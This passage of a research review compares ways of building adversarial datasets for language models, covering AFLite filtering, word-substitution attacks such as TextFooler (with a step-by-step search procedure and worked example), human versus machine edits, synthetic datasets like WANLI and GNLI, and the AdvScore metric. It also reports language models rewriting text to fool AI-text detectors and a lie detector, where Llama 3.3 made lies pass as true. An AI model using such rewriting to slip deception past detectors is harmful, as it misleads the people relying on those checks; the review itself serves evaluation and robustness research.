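The human scores show that WinoGrande's questions mostly remained fair, but AFLite damaged their paired design by deleting some questions and keeping their twins. Twins are useful because a model that relies on word associations will tend to give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the final questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half. According to the latter paper, many of the remaining sentences also don't meet the original criteria for Winograd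 schemas.

AFLite can also delete questions that are easy for good reasons. One deleted example involves a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model can solve this by matching the positive words "exciting" and "loved", which Sakaguchi and colleagues treat as an undesirable shortcut. But a person might reason in much the same way, since people tend to love what excites them.

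### How the filter distorts a test

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to the inference dataset SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when they trained and tested it on the filtered data. When they trained it on a random sample of the same size, it scored 88.3% on the original test set, so the smaller training set accounts for little of the drop. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite kept a disproportionate share of ambiguous or mislabeled items.

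Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more thoroughly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered only the test data, trained the models as usual, and repeated the process on four datasets with 18 models as the filter. Stronger filters generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

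These harder tests were not very good at comparing models, because the rankings changed depending on which model had done the filtering. A model usually fell several places when the filter came from the same pretrained model. This is a serious problem for a leaderboard, since the choice of filter can partly decide which model wins. BERT-Large was both the filter and the top scorer on HellaSwag, but it could have been penalized and still come first because the other models tested were weaker.

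Some of the instability is probably noise, though that doesn't make the test any more useful. Phang and colleagues point out that when a strong filter pushes every model's accuracy to between 35% and 45%, a few extra correct answers can change the ranking.

The filters also disproportionately kept items on which people disagreed. Each SNLI and MNLI test item has labels from five people, and average agreement on the surviving items fell as the filter got stronger. The items that AFLite deleted in the first round had consistently high agreement. Some of the disputed items may be valid but difficult, and others may have the wrong label. Scoring a model against a single majority label treats both the same. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict the whole distribution of human answers. Filtering with several different models might reduce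 the penalty for any one of them, but it wouldn't resolve the disputed labels.

People who write against a live model can create a similar bias. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, for example, RoBERTa scored below chance, while most other models scored close to chance. Phang and colleagues had too few human-written datasets to compare the size of the two effects.

### Filtered data for training

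These distortions all concern tests. There is less evidence on training, but it shows that a filter can improve a test and still ruin the training set.

WinoGrande is the clearest case. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had filtered out. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 that AFLite kept, it scored at chance. Training on 10,234 questions drawn at random from the full training set gave 74.7%, so the small number of questions doesn't explain the result. The result is largely to be expected, because AFLite deletes any question whose answer a classifier can predict after training on other questions. Learning from one of the remaining questions therefore helps little with the next.

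Le Bras and colleagues got better results with SNLI, where a milder filter kept 182,000 of 550,000 training examples. They tested RoBERTa on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that assume a sentence follows from a passage whenever it reuses the passage's words. In one of its three categories, accuracy was 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random 182,000 examples, and 46.3% after training on the filtered ones. Accuracy rose in the other two categories as well. Filtered SNLI was also a better starting point for Adversarial NLI. With further training on the first round's data, it raised accuracy on that round from 58.5% to 65.1%, but the gains on later rounds were less than three points.

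On most of the other tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. So the filter seems to have helped mainly against the word-matching shortcuts that models learn from SNLI. It probably worked better on SNLI than on WinoGrande because it was less strict and left about twenty times as many examples.

The results were less favorable for images. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to select 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested the trained models on unusual photographs that are hard to classify. Their largest model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. AFLite's 1.9-point gain over random selection was much smaller than the 10.2-point loss from discarding the easy images.

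Replacing endings doesn't discard questions, but it can teach a model to recognize a particular generator. BERT-Large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow questions, which have no counterpart in SWAG, it scored 28%, barely above chance.

SWAG was more useful as a supplement to a small amount of human-written data. BERT scored 51.6% on CODAH after training on about 560 CODAH questions, and 63.2% when it trained on SWAG first. With four times as many CODAH questions, the benefit of adding SWAG shrank to two points.

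## Automatic edits of existing text compared with human edits

An editing program changes existing examples rather than selecting from them, as a filter does. It usually starts with a text that the target model classifies correctly, such as a positive film review, and swaps words until the model gets it wrong. This is attractive to anyone who needs training data because the edited review needs no new label if it still reads as positive. Most of the dispute about these programs is over how often edited texts still fit their original labels.

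### How a word-substitution search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later studies often use as a baseline. It sees the target model's confidence scores but not its weights. For each text, the program does the following:

1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much their absence changes the prediction, ignoring function words such as "the".
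2. For the top-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any that changes the sentence too much, according to a separate model that measures similarity.
4. If any remaining replacement flips the prediction, it uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

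In this invented example, a model is 90% confident that "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" is positive. Deleting "superb" lowers confidence to 55%, the largest drop for any word, so the program tries to replace that word first. No synonym flips the prediction, but "terrific" lowers confidence the most, to 62%, so the program keeps it and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performing" lowers confidence to 45%, and the model now classifies the review as negative. A person would still call it positive, though "the performing is terrific" is clumsy English.

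Each trial requires one query to the target model. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 60 queries for inference sentences of about 8 words, 166 for 20-word film reviews, 1,134 for 215-word reviews and 4,403 for 885-word news articles. On the short reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words. Changing the same share of words at random positions left accuracy at 68.3%, so much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step.

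Jin and colleagues also had people label a sample of the edited texts. The labels matched those of the originals for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the inference sentences. An edit is more likely to change an inference label than a review label. For example, if a passage mentions a kid running, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not.

### People under the same rules

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people could make better edits than a program under the same restrictions. They had 43 crowdworkers edit 170 IMDb film reviews to fool a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8% of test reviews correctly. Workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve meaning and grammar. After each round of changes, the interface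 showed the model's new prediction and highlighted the words that influenced it most. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review.

The researchers then ran four programs on the same reviews and model. Besides TextFooler, they used Genetic, which evolves a population of candidate edits; BAE, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context; and SememePSO, which combines a dictionary of basic units of meaning with a more exhaustive search. Other crowdworkers rated the sentiment and naturalness of the resulting reviews on five-point scales.

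The restrictions made the task much harder for people. The workers fooled the model 80% of the time when they could write their own review, and 86% of the time when they could swap words without regard to meaning or grammar. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, they succeeded only 49% of the time, and researchers with experience in language processing did worse.

| Editor | Fooled the model | Kept the sentiment, if successful | Both (estimate) | Added grammar errors | Queries per valid success |
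|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

Each estimate is the product of the values in the two columns before it. They are approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

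People did worst at preserving the sentiment, which keeps the label correct. One likely reason is that TextFooler can only choose near-synonyms, while workers could choose a word that changed the reviewer's verdict.

However, the sentiment test was easy for all the edits to pass, because changing a few words rarely alters the overall verdict of a long review. In one example, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. The review's label was still correct, even though the edited sentence meant the opposite of the original.

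Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, naturalness fell by 0.50 points in human edits and 0.67 in TextFooler's. It fell by about 0.2 for BAE and SememePSO and rose slightly for Genetic. None of the programs differed significantly from people, but the comparison included only about 50 human edits, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People's clearest advantage was that they used fewer queries, though the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries needed to highlight influential words. Highlighting takes about one query per word, and the IMDb reviews that Jin and colleagues used averaged 215 words. If the reviews in this comparison were of similar length, the full human count would be over 200, not far below BAE's. It would still be less than half of TextFooler's count and a small fraction of the other two methods' counts.

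Workers used fewer queries but took an average of 111 minutes to edit four reviews, or almost half an hour each. A program can probably run 500 queries on a model of this size in seconds. Human editing is therefore more attractive when the target model's owner limits or charges for queries. Newer programs can also work within such limits, but their edits are often poor. *LBA* (2026) compared five programs, and the best scored only 38% on a measure of fluency judged by GPT-4o.

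### How many edits pass a stricter check

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) judged TextFooler's edits much less favorably in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They had ten people rate each example from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, and counted an average of at least 4 ("agree") as a pass. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's edited texts and 32% of Genetic's had more errors than the originals.

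The wording of the question probably explains some of the disagreement with Jin and colleagues, who asked whether the two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

They then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning, and added the grammar checker to the search. On five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect, and removing it raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. But because the limits are fixed, the strict version probably also rejects some valid edits that a person would accept.

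Loose limits can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than Genetic, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, Genetic's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits) but used about 40 times as many queries.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analyzed did not preserve meaning. This is compatible with the 82% to 93% that Mozes and colleagues report for programs, because an edit can change what a sentence means without changing the label of the whole text. The label matters more for training a classifier, but a correctly labeled sentence like "A grates, lanky flick", one of TextFooler's edits, is unlikely to prepare a model for text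 that people write.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked edits on a larger scale in *Adversarial GLUE* to build the AdvGLUE benchmark. They edited examples from five tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. An edit had to fool three models, and word-level edits could change no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labeled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose the original label. After these checks, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentiment fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, and no method exceeded 11% on any task.

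Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the edits either changed the meaning or misled people. This overstates the problem, because 60% to 80% of the examples failed automatic checks before anyone read them. Many of those may have been valid edits that exploited a quirk of one model. For example, two older models correctly classified about 85% of the IMDb reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool BERT. Of the examples people saw, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so people probably accepted between a third and a half. Checkers confirmed a slightly higher share of the apparent model errors among the human-written examples of Adversarial NLI, although the rules were different.

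TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos, was the best method by this test. On MNLI, its success rate after checking was 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler. A likely reason is that a reader can correct a misspelling but can't recover the original word from a bad synonym.

### What training on edits improves

Jin and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's edits to BERT's training data helped slightly. The model's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on inference.

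Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness with either TextFooler's edits or the stricter ones. TextFooler's edits slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter ones slightly raised it. Because robustness varied widely between trained copies, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one copy and seen an improvement by chance.

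The stricter search also yielded only 825 usable edits from 9,595 reviews. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the supply of labeled source texts limits all such methods, and presents a model trained to write new examples from scratch instead.

Hauser and colleagues were more successful. They report that training on data similar to the attacks prevented many of them, and that an additional step after training cut the attacks' success rates below 5%. But this protects against further word swaps of the same kind, and none of the three training experiments tested the models on attacks written by people.

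AdvGLUE offers some indirect evidence because it also includes 193 human-written examples from Adversarial NLI. Wang and colleagues tested RoBERTa with ordinary training and with two methods, SMART and FreeLB, that perturb the model's internal representation of words instead of editing the text. With SMART, RoBERTa's average accuracy across five kinds of word edit rose from 56.0% to 62.0%, but its accuracy on the Adversarial NLI examples stayed about the same (15.5%, compared with 16.6% under ordinary training). With FreeLB, accuracy on word edits fell to 52.3%, while accuracy on the Adversarial NLI examples rose to 29.0%.

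So making a model resistant to word edits doesn't seem to make it resistant to examples written by people. That makes sense if writers mostly exploit numbers and outside facts, as they did in Adversarial NLI, since swapping synonyms doesn't teach a model about either. However, FreeLB's gain may be partly illusory, because many of the Adversarial NLI examples were written to fool RoBERTa. A copy of RoBERTa trained differently could score higher just because nobody had targeted it.

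### Edits by language models

Researchers still use word-substitution programs, which still make the same kinds of mistakes. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies them to language models that review scientific papers, and in one example a program replaces "implicit" with "explicit". In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), another program changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

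A language model can instead rewrite the whole text, which avoids most of the broken grammar. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used six leading language models to rewrite texts to fool detectors of AI-written text. Three annotators checked 300 of the rewrites, and at least 92% were fluent and stayed on topic. However, staying on topic is a much weaker requirement than AdvGLUE's agreement on the label.

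The closest successor to the experiment of Mozes and colleagues is the lie-detector study, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, which shares one of its researchers. People and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, received the same instructions and up to ten tries, with feedback after each. (The paper describes the 2021 experiment as finding that human edits stayed valid more often than automatic ones, but the sentiment ratings show the opposite.)

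| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true statement look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People no longer had an advantage in queries, averaging 4.5 attempts to reach their best result compared with 3.0 for the model. Their rewrites also strayed further from the original meaning. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites (about 24%) for this reason and none of the model's, but they had already excluded 16% of the model's attempts because the resulting statement was too short.

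Much of the model's success with lies came from rewording alone. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt with the adversarial instructions. The model's rewrites tended to look more truthful whichever goal it was given, while people adjusted their wording in opposite directions for the two goals.

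A developer who trained a lie detector on Llama 3.3's rewrites would get plenty of lies that look true but almost no true statements that look like lies. The overall success rate, which was about the same for people and the model, would not show this imbalance. The experiment used one detector and simple instructions, and a stronger model might be able to produce both kinds of rewrite. The researchers chose Llama 3.3 because it had outperformed two other open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

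## Generated questions and inference pairs against crowdsourced ones

A language model can also write whole questions or sentence pairs instead of editing existing ones. This avoids the shortage of source texts that limits word-substitution programs, but the new examples need labels and may not be difficult. The best-documented projects approach difficulty differently. SynQA's generator learned from questions that had already fooled a model. For WANLI, GPT-3 copied the pattern of examples that were hard for another model to learn. A later project at Google DeepMind aimed for variety and had no target model. Comparing them gives some idea of whether model generation adds harder examples, more examples, or a wider spread of patterns that people had already written.

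### SynQA: imitating questions that fooled a model

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, started from about 40,000 human-written questions. These were 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and AdversarialQA, whose 30,000 training questions had all fooled a reading model. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Select passages from Wikipedia.
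2. Have a model pick out stretches of each passage that could serve as answers.
3. Give a question generator, trained on the human-written questions, a passage and one of these answers, and have it write a matching question.
4. Have other question-answering models answer the new question, and use their answers to discard or relabel doubtful items.

Suppose a passage describes a lighthouse that was automated in 1984, although the keeper's family stayed in the cottage until 1991. The second step picks "1991" as the answer, and the generator writes "When did the cottage become empty?" If the checking models also answer "1991", the question stays. If the second step had picked "1984" and the generator had written the same question, relabeling could replace the wrong answer with the right one.

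The last step involves a trade-off, because a question that the checking models disagree about may be either broken or difficult in the way the developers want. Relabeling saves some of these questions, but only if the checking models can find the answer between them. The pipeline is therefore unlikely to produce many usable questions that none of its checkers can answer. The generator also gets no feedback from a target model, so any difficulty in its questions has to come from imitating the human-written ones.

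SynQA contains 314,811 synthetic questions, almost eight for every human-written one. Adding them to the training data improved the best previous result on AdversarialQA by 3.7 F1. It also improved results on nine of the twelve datasets in MRQA, a standard collection of question-answering tests. These gains are not directly comparable with the results of the randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, where adversarial questions mostly lowered scores on outside datasets. That experiment trained models on adversarial questions in place of ordinary ones, while SynQA supplemented a large set of human-written data.

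A model could improve on AdversarialQA just by learning its writers' habits, so the live test, in which crowdworkers wrote new questions to fool the trained models, is more convincing. The workers fooled a model trained only on human-written questions 17.6% of the time, and one also trained on SynQA 8.8% of the time. Both figures are averages across workers, so a few prolific writers don't dominate the result.

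However, models trained only on synthetic questions did worse than models trained on human data. Adding more synthetic questions did not clearly help either. When Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues trained a model on an extended set with 1.5 million additional synthetic questions, workers fooled it 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% without them. The difference could be partly noise, but it is not evidence that the benefit of synthetic questions came from their volume.

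### WANLI: copying the pattern of hard examples

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a model to find examples worth imitating. They trained RoBERTa for five epochs (passes through the data) on MNLI, which has 393,000 crowdsourced training pairs, and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct label varied from one epoch to the next. A model gets easy pairs right in every epoch and usually gets mislabeled ones wrong in every epoch. They called a pair "ambiguous" if the model's confidence varied widely. Earlier work had found that training on such pairs makes models more robust.

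The most ambiguous quarter of each MNLI label class provided 98,176 seed pairs. For each seed, the researchers found four other MNLI pairs with the same label and similar RoBERTa representations. Such pairs tend to share a type of reasoning rather than a topic. In one seed, the premise is that each part has a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that it has a 95% chance of having one. In one of its neighbors, a destination is less crowded in spring, autumn and winter, so it is most crowded in summer. Given all five pairs, GPT-3 wrote that 1% of the seats were vacant, so 99% were occupied. GPT-3 only had to continue the pattern, without having to solve an inference problem or fool a model.

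GPT-3 produced 372,404 well-formed pairs, many of them useless. In 79,278, for example, the two sentences were identical apart from punctuation and capitals. After removing the obvious failures, the researchers had 287,241 pairs and wanted to keep the ambiguous half. They couldn't measure ambiguity directly, because RoBERTa had never trained on these pairs and the pairs had no confirmed labels. Instead, they ran each pair through the copies of RoBERTa saved after each epoch and calculated

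σ = max over labels *y* of SD(*p*₁(*y*), …, *p*₅(*y*)),

where *p*ₑ(*y*) is the probability that the copy from epoch *e* gives to label *y*, and SD is the standard deviation. If the five probabilities for "neutral" are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, their standard deviation is about 0.22. If they are all between 0.96 and 0.99, it is about 0.01. The pair's score is the largest of the values for the three labels. On held-out MNLI pairs, this estimate had a correlation of 0.53 with the real measure, so it is a fairly rough substitute.

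People then reviewed 118,724 of the remaining pairs. Two workers saw each pair, and each could revise, label or discard it. The researchers dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, and kept a revision only if both workers revised the pair. They were cautious about revisions because workers who edited freely in the pilots often reintroduced the telltale phrasing of earlier crowdsourced datasets. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, and people revised only 3.54% of them.

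So people contributed labels much more than text, but the labels were essential. The seeds were split evenly among the three labels, and so were the pairs that passed the filter, going by the labels GPT-3 was supposed to reproduce. Yet people classified only 15% of the final pairs as contradictions, so more than half of GPT-3's intended contradictions were probably something else. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 often failed to reproduce contradictions because it was trained mostly on coherent text.

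Even careful people often disagreed about WANLI's pairs. When two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. Two of the researchers later labeled 80 of the disputed pairs themselves and agreed on only 49% of them. For example, a third opinion wouldn't settle whether a fall in violent crime "by almost half" contradicts the claim that it has not fallen by half. Because the test set includes these random labels, a model will sometimes be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

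### WANLI compared with crowdsourced data

RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests when trained on WANLI than on MNLI, which is almost four times as large. The table shows three of them. HANS tests for word-matching shortcuts, and Diagnostics is an expert-curated test of many linguistic phenomena.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Diagnostics | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 68.5% | 32.4% |
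| MNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 71.2% | 64.7% | 29.0% |
| MNLI, most ambiguous pairs | 103,000 | 74.9% | 65.0% | 32.7% |
| MNLI, filtered with AFLite | 103,000 | 73.7% | 60.5% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial NLI | 163,000 | 80.6% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 88.6% | 72.8% | 56.6% |

The smaller MNLI sets help test whether WANLI worked only because it came from hard examples. On Adversarial NLI, models trained on the most ambiguous MNLI pairs scored more than 8 points below those trained on WANLI, and on HANS they scored 14 below. Writing new pairs in the same pattern therefore seems to have helped more than selecting existing hard ones.

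It isn't certain that GPT-3 caused the improvement, though. WANLI also had newer labels, from workers who had passed a qualification test (69 of the 300 who took it did) and received detailed guidelines and individual feedback. Better labels could explain part of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require collecting another dataset, which Liu and colleagues say would have been too expensive.

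In the most direct comparison with human adversarial writing, models trained on WANLI scored about 9 points higher on HANS and 7 points higher on Diagnostics than models trained on Adversarial NLI, but 14 points lower on the Adversarial NLI test. Some of that gap may come from models learning the phrasing of Adversarial NLI's writers. Another likely reason is that many Adversarial NLI examples depend on outside facts, and Liu and colleagues argue that using such facts is a separate skill from inference. Their objection is reasonable if Adversarial NLI is used to test inference, but less so if the aim is to prepare a model for human attackers, who can use any method that works.

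Some adversarial data helps only the kind of model used to select it, but WANLI also helped T5, a Google model that had played no part in the process. T5 scored 86.3% on HANS after training on WANLI, compared with 76.4% after training on MNLI, and its gain on Adversarial NLI was similar.

The main drawback was on ordinary data, where RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 90.3% to 80.2% when it was trained on WANLI instead of MNLI. Training on both datasets almost eliminated this loss but also removed much of the benefit on other tests, and accuracy fell to 82.0% on HANS and 36.8% on Adversarial NLI. Liu and colleagues conclude that a large number of easy examples can do harm.

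Having a machine write WANLI's pairs removed some artifacts of human writing but added artifacts from the generator. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair predicted the label correctly 41.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% for an equally large sample of MNLI. But words such as "second" and "was" had become clues to the label, for no obvious reason, and the United States accounted for 46% of the places mentioned, up from 26% in MNLI.

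### Synthetic inference pairs without human review

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, removed the human labeling step. A language model generated types of text, and the researchers chose 38 of them, including recipes, legal documents and phone conversations. The model then generated short and paragraph-length passages of each type. For each passage, a second model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, generated a sentence and its label. The resulting dataset, GNLI, contains 684,929 pairs.

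People were still involved indirectly, because the second model had learned the task from MNLI's human-labeled pairs. When the researchers only described the task in a prompt, the examples were poor. The generator's size also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter model often copied part of the passage to produce a sentence that followed from it, or added "not" to produce a contradiction.

Three of the researchers checked 500 pairs. At least two of them agreed on the label for 490, and the machine's label matched theirs on 80.4% of those. It matched on 89.5% of the 344 pairs where all three agreed, so about one label in ten was wrong even on clear cases. That error rate is probably tolerable for training, since the models still improved, but it would be far too high for a test set.

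GNLI is a useful comparison because it is large and varied but not adversarial. Its pipeline didn't select for pairs that a model got wrong. The researchers trained T5 models of several sizes on GNLI and on the existing datasets, then tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 tests of whether a text is factually consistent with its source. TRUE scores a model by how well it ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, and 50 is chance.

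| Training data | TRUE, 60M-parameter model | TRUE, 11B-parameter model | Adversarial NLI, 11B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 82.8 | 55.4% |
| Adversarial NLI | 51.8 | 83.0 | 73.4% |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 83.7 | 60.0% |
| All three | 65.3 | 85.7 | not reported |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 85.8 | 57.9% |

GNLI was clearly the best training set for the small model on TRUE. The small model learned almost nothing from Adversarial NLI that helped on TRUE, which suggests that weak models learn little from hard examples. With the large model, training on GNLI no longer gave better results than training on the three older datasets combined.

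Models trained on GNLI did slightly worse on the human-written Adversarial NLI than models trained on WANLI, even though GNLI has more than six times as many pairs. Adding GNLI to Adversarial NLI's own training data didn't help. The large model's accuracy went from 73.4% to 72.9%, and the small model's fell from 48.3% to 37.9%, presumably because the easier pairs outnumbered the adversarial ones by about four to one.

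GNLI's gains on TRUE don't seem to come from its size, since Hosseini and colleagues report that 392,000 pairs, the size of MNLI, worked about as well as the full set. Variety is a better explanation, but they didn't have people write pairs for the same 38 types of text, so it isn't clear that the machine-written pairs were better than crowdsourced ones would have been. Matching the data to the task helped more than general variety. The large model scored 88.1 on TRUE after training on TrueTeacher, another synthetic dataset, made up of machine-written summaries labeled for factual consistency.

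### What the machine contributed

| Dataset | Human input | Machine input | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynQA | About 40,000 questions, 30,000 of them written to fool a model | Answers, questions and filtering for 314,811 items | New attacks by crowdworkers | Fooled 8.8% of the time, against 17.6% without SynQA |
| WANLI | MNLI as a source of patterns; labels for every new pair | Search for hard patterns; almost all the text | Adversarial NLI, with RoBERTa | 41.1%, against 32.4% for MNLI and 55.2% for Adversarial NLI's own training data |
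| GNLI | MNLI to train the generator; choice of 38 text types | Text and labels for 684,929 pairs | Adversarial NLI, with the largest T5 | 57.9%, against 55.4% for MNLI and 73.4% for Adversarial NLI's own training data |

The evidence suggests that the variety of training examples matters more than their difficulty or number. SynQA's generator applied tricks from human-written questions to many more passages and answers, and GPT-3 rewrote a pattern about defective parts as one about vacant seats. This variety can help because a model may memorize an example if it sees the trick only once, but has a better chance of learning the reasoning if it sees the trick in twenty settings.

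A generator that reproduces existing patterns depends on people or another program to find them first. People found the patterns for SynQA by attacking models, while a program found those for WANLI, but only among pairs that people had already written for MNLI. If no seed example exposes a weakness, the synthetic data will probably miss it too, however many examples the generator writes.

The conclusion is limited because the generators are old. WANLI used the second-largest GPT-3 model in November 2021, and that model's trouble with contradictions is weak evidence about models in 2026. A current model could probably label most of these pairs reliably, and it might invent kinds of difficulty that aren't in the seed. Testing this would require comparing a current generator with human writers, using the same target and checks.

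### Harder for models than for people

Such a comparison also needs a measure that doesn't reward bad questions. A question that defeats every model may be a good adversarial example, or it may be ambiguous or simply hard for everyone. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* proposes a score, AdvScore, that tries to separate these cases by having people and models answer the same questions. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

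*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Discriminability (γ) determines how quickly that probability rises with skill. If a question asks for "a capital of Georgia" without specifying the state or the country, skill hardly affects who gets it right, so γ is close to zero.

AdvScore then compares a skilled person with a skilled model, defined by averaging those with above-average skill in each group. Let μ be the person's probability of answering correctly minus the model's, δ a measure of disagreement among the most skilled people, and κ a bonus between 0 and 1 for discriminability. The score is

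AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The definition of κ involves an integral over all skill levels, but it simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ) when γ is positive.

Suppose a question has difficulty 1 and discriminability 2, the skilled person has skill 1.5 and the skilled model has skill 0.5. The person has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the model 27%, so μ is 0.46. If δ is 0.1, the score is 0.46 / 1.1 × 1.86, or about 0.78. If discriminability were zero, both chances would be 50% and the score would be zero. An ambiguous question therefore gets no credit even if most models fail it.

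The paper scores four datasets against models released up to 2024. Its own set, AdvQA, scored highest, at 0.31. Experts wrote 399 questions for it, and 182 remained after review by an editor and a series of matches between people and models. *Trick Me If You Can*'s questions scored 0.13, down sharply from 2020. FM2, a set of fact-checking claims, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21. Negative scores mean that skilled models had become more likely than skilled people to answer correctly, so those two sets were no longer adversarial by this measure.

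AdvQA's writers had practiced against much weaker models, including DistilBERT and T5, in spring 2023, so its result suggests that careful experts can find weaknesses that persist in later models. However, the newest models in the analysis date from 2024, so the scores don't show how difficult AdvQA would be for current systems.

AdvScore would work just as well on machine-written questions and could put them on the same scale as human-written ones, but it needs many human answers. Scoring AdvQA's 182 questions took 1,839 responses from 172 people. Collecting answers at that rate for SynQA's 314,811 questions would be impractical, so a developer would have to score a sample.

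Simulating the people would be cheaper but could distort AdvScore. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones on scales of computer and mobile-device skills. On the computer scale, the simulated respondents' average skill estimate was 2.4 points higher and their spread was 38% smaller. If the same happened with trivia, AdvScore would overestimate what skilled people can answer, so a question that was hard for everyone could look like one that only models fail.

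That mistake is plausible, since questions written with a model's help can be harder for people. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), 25 students on an operating-systems course scored significantly lower on exam questions written with a language model's help than on questions written by people alone. No superficial features distinguished the two sets. The study didn't test models on the questions, but if models did well on the model-assisted ones, those would have a negative AdvScore.

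Language models can be unreliable at screening out bad questions. In a 2025 competition, language models wrote questions about teaching materials, answered them and graded the answers. The organizers tested the graders by shuffling a question's words, replacing them with random text or swapping in a question about other material. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports that the baseline grader's average rating fell only from 65 to 49, although almost all of these questions were nonsense. Some answering systems may have earned good ratings by pointing out that a question made no sense, but the organizers doubt that this explains such a small drop. A pipeline that relied on such a grader could accept broken questions as adversarial ones.

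## Crowdworkers and language models as attackers of dialogue assistants

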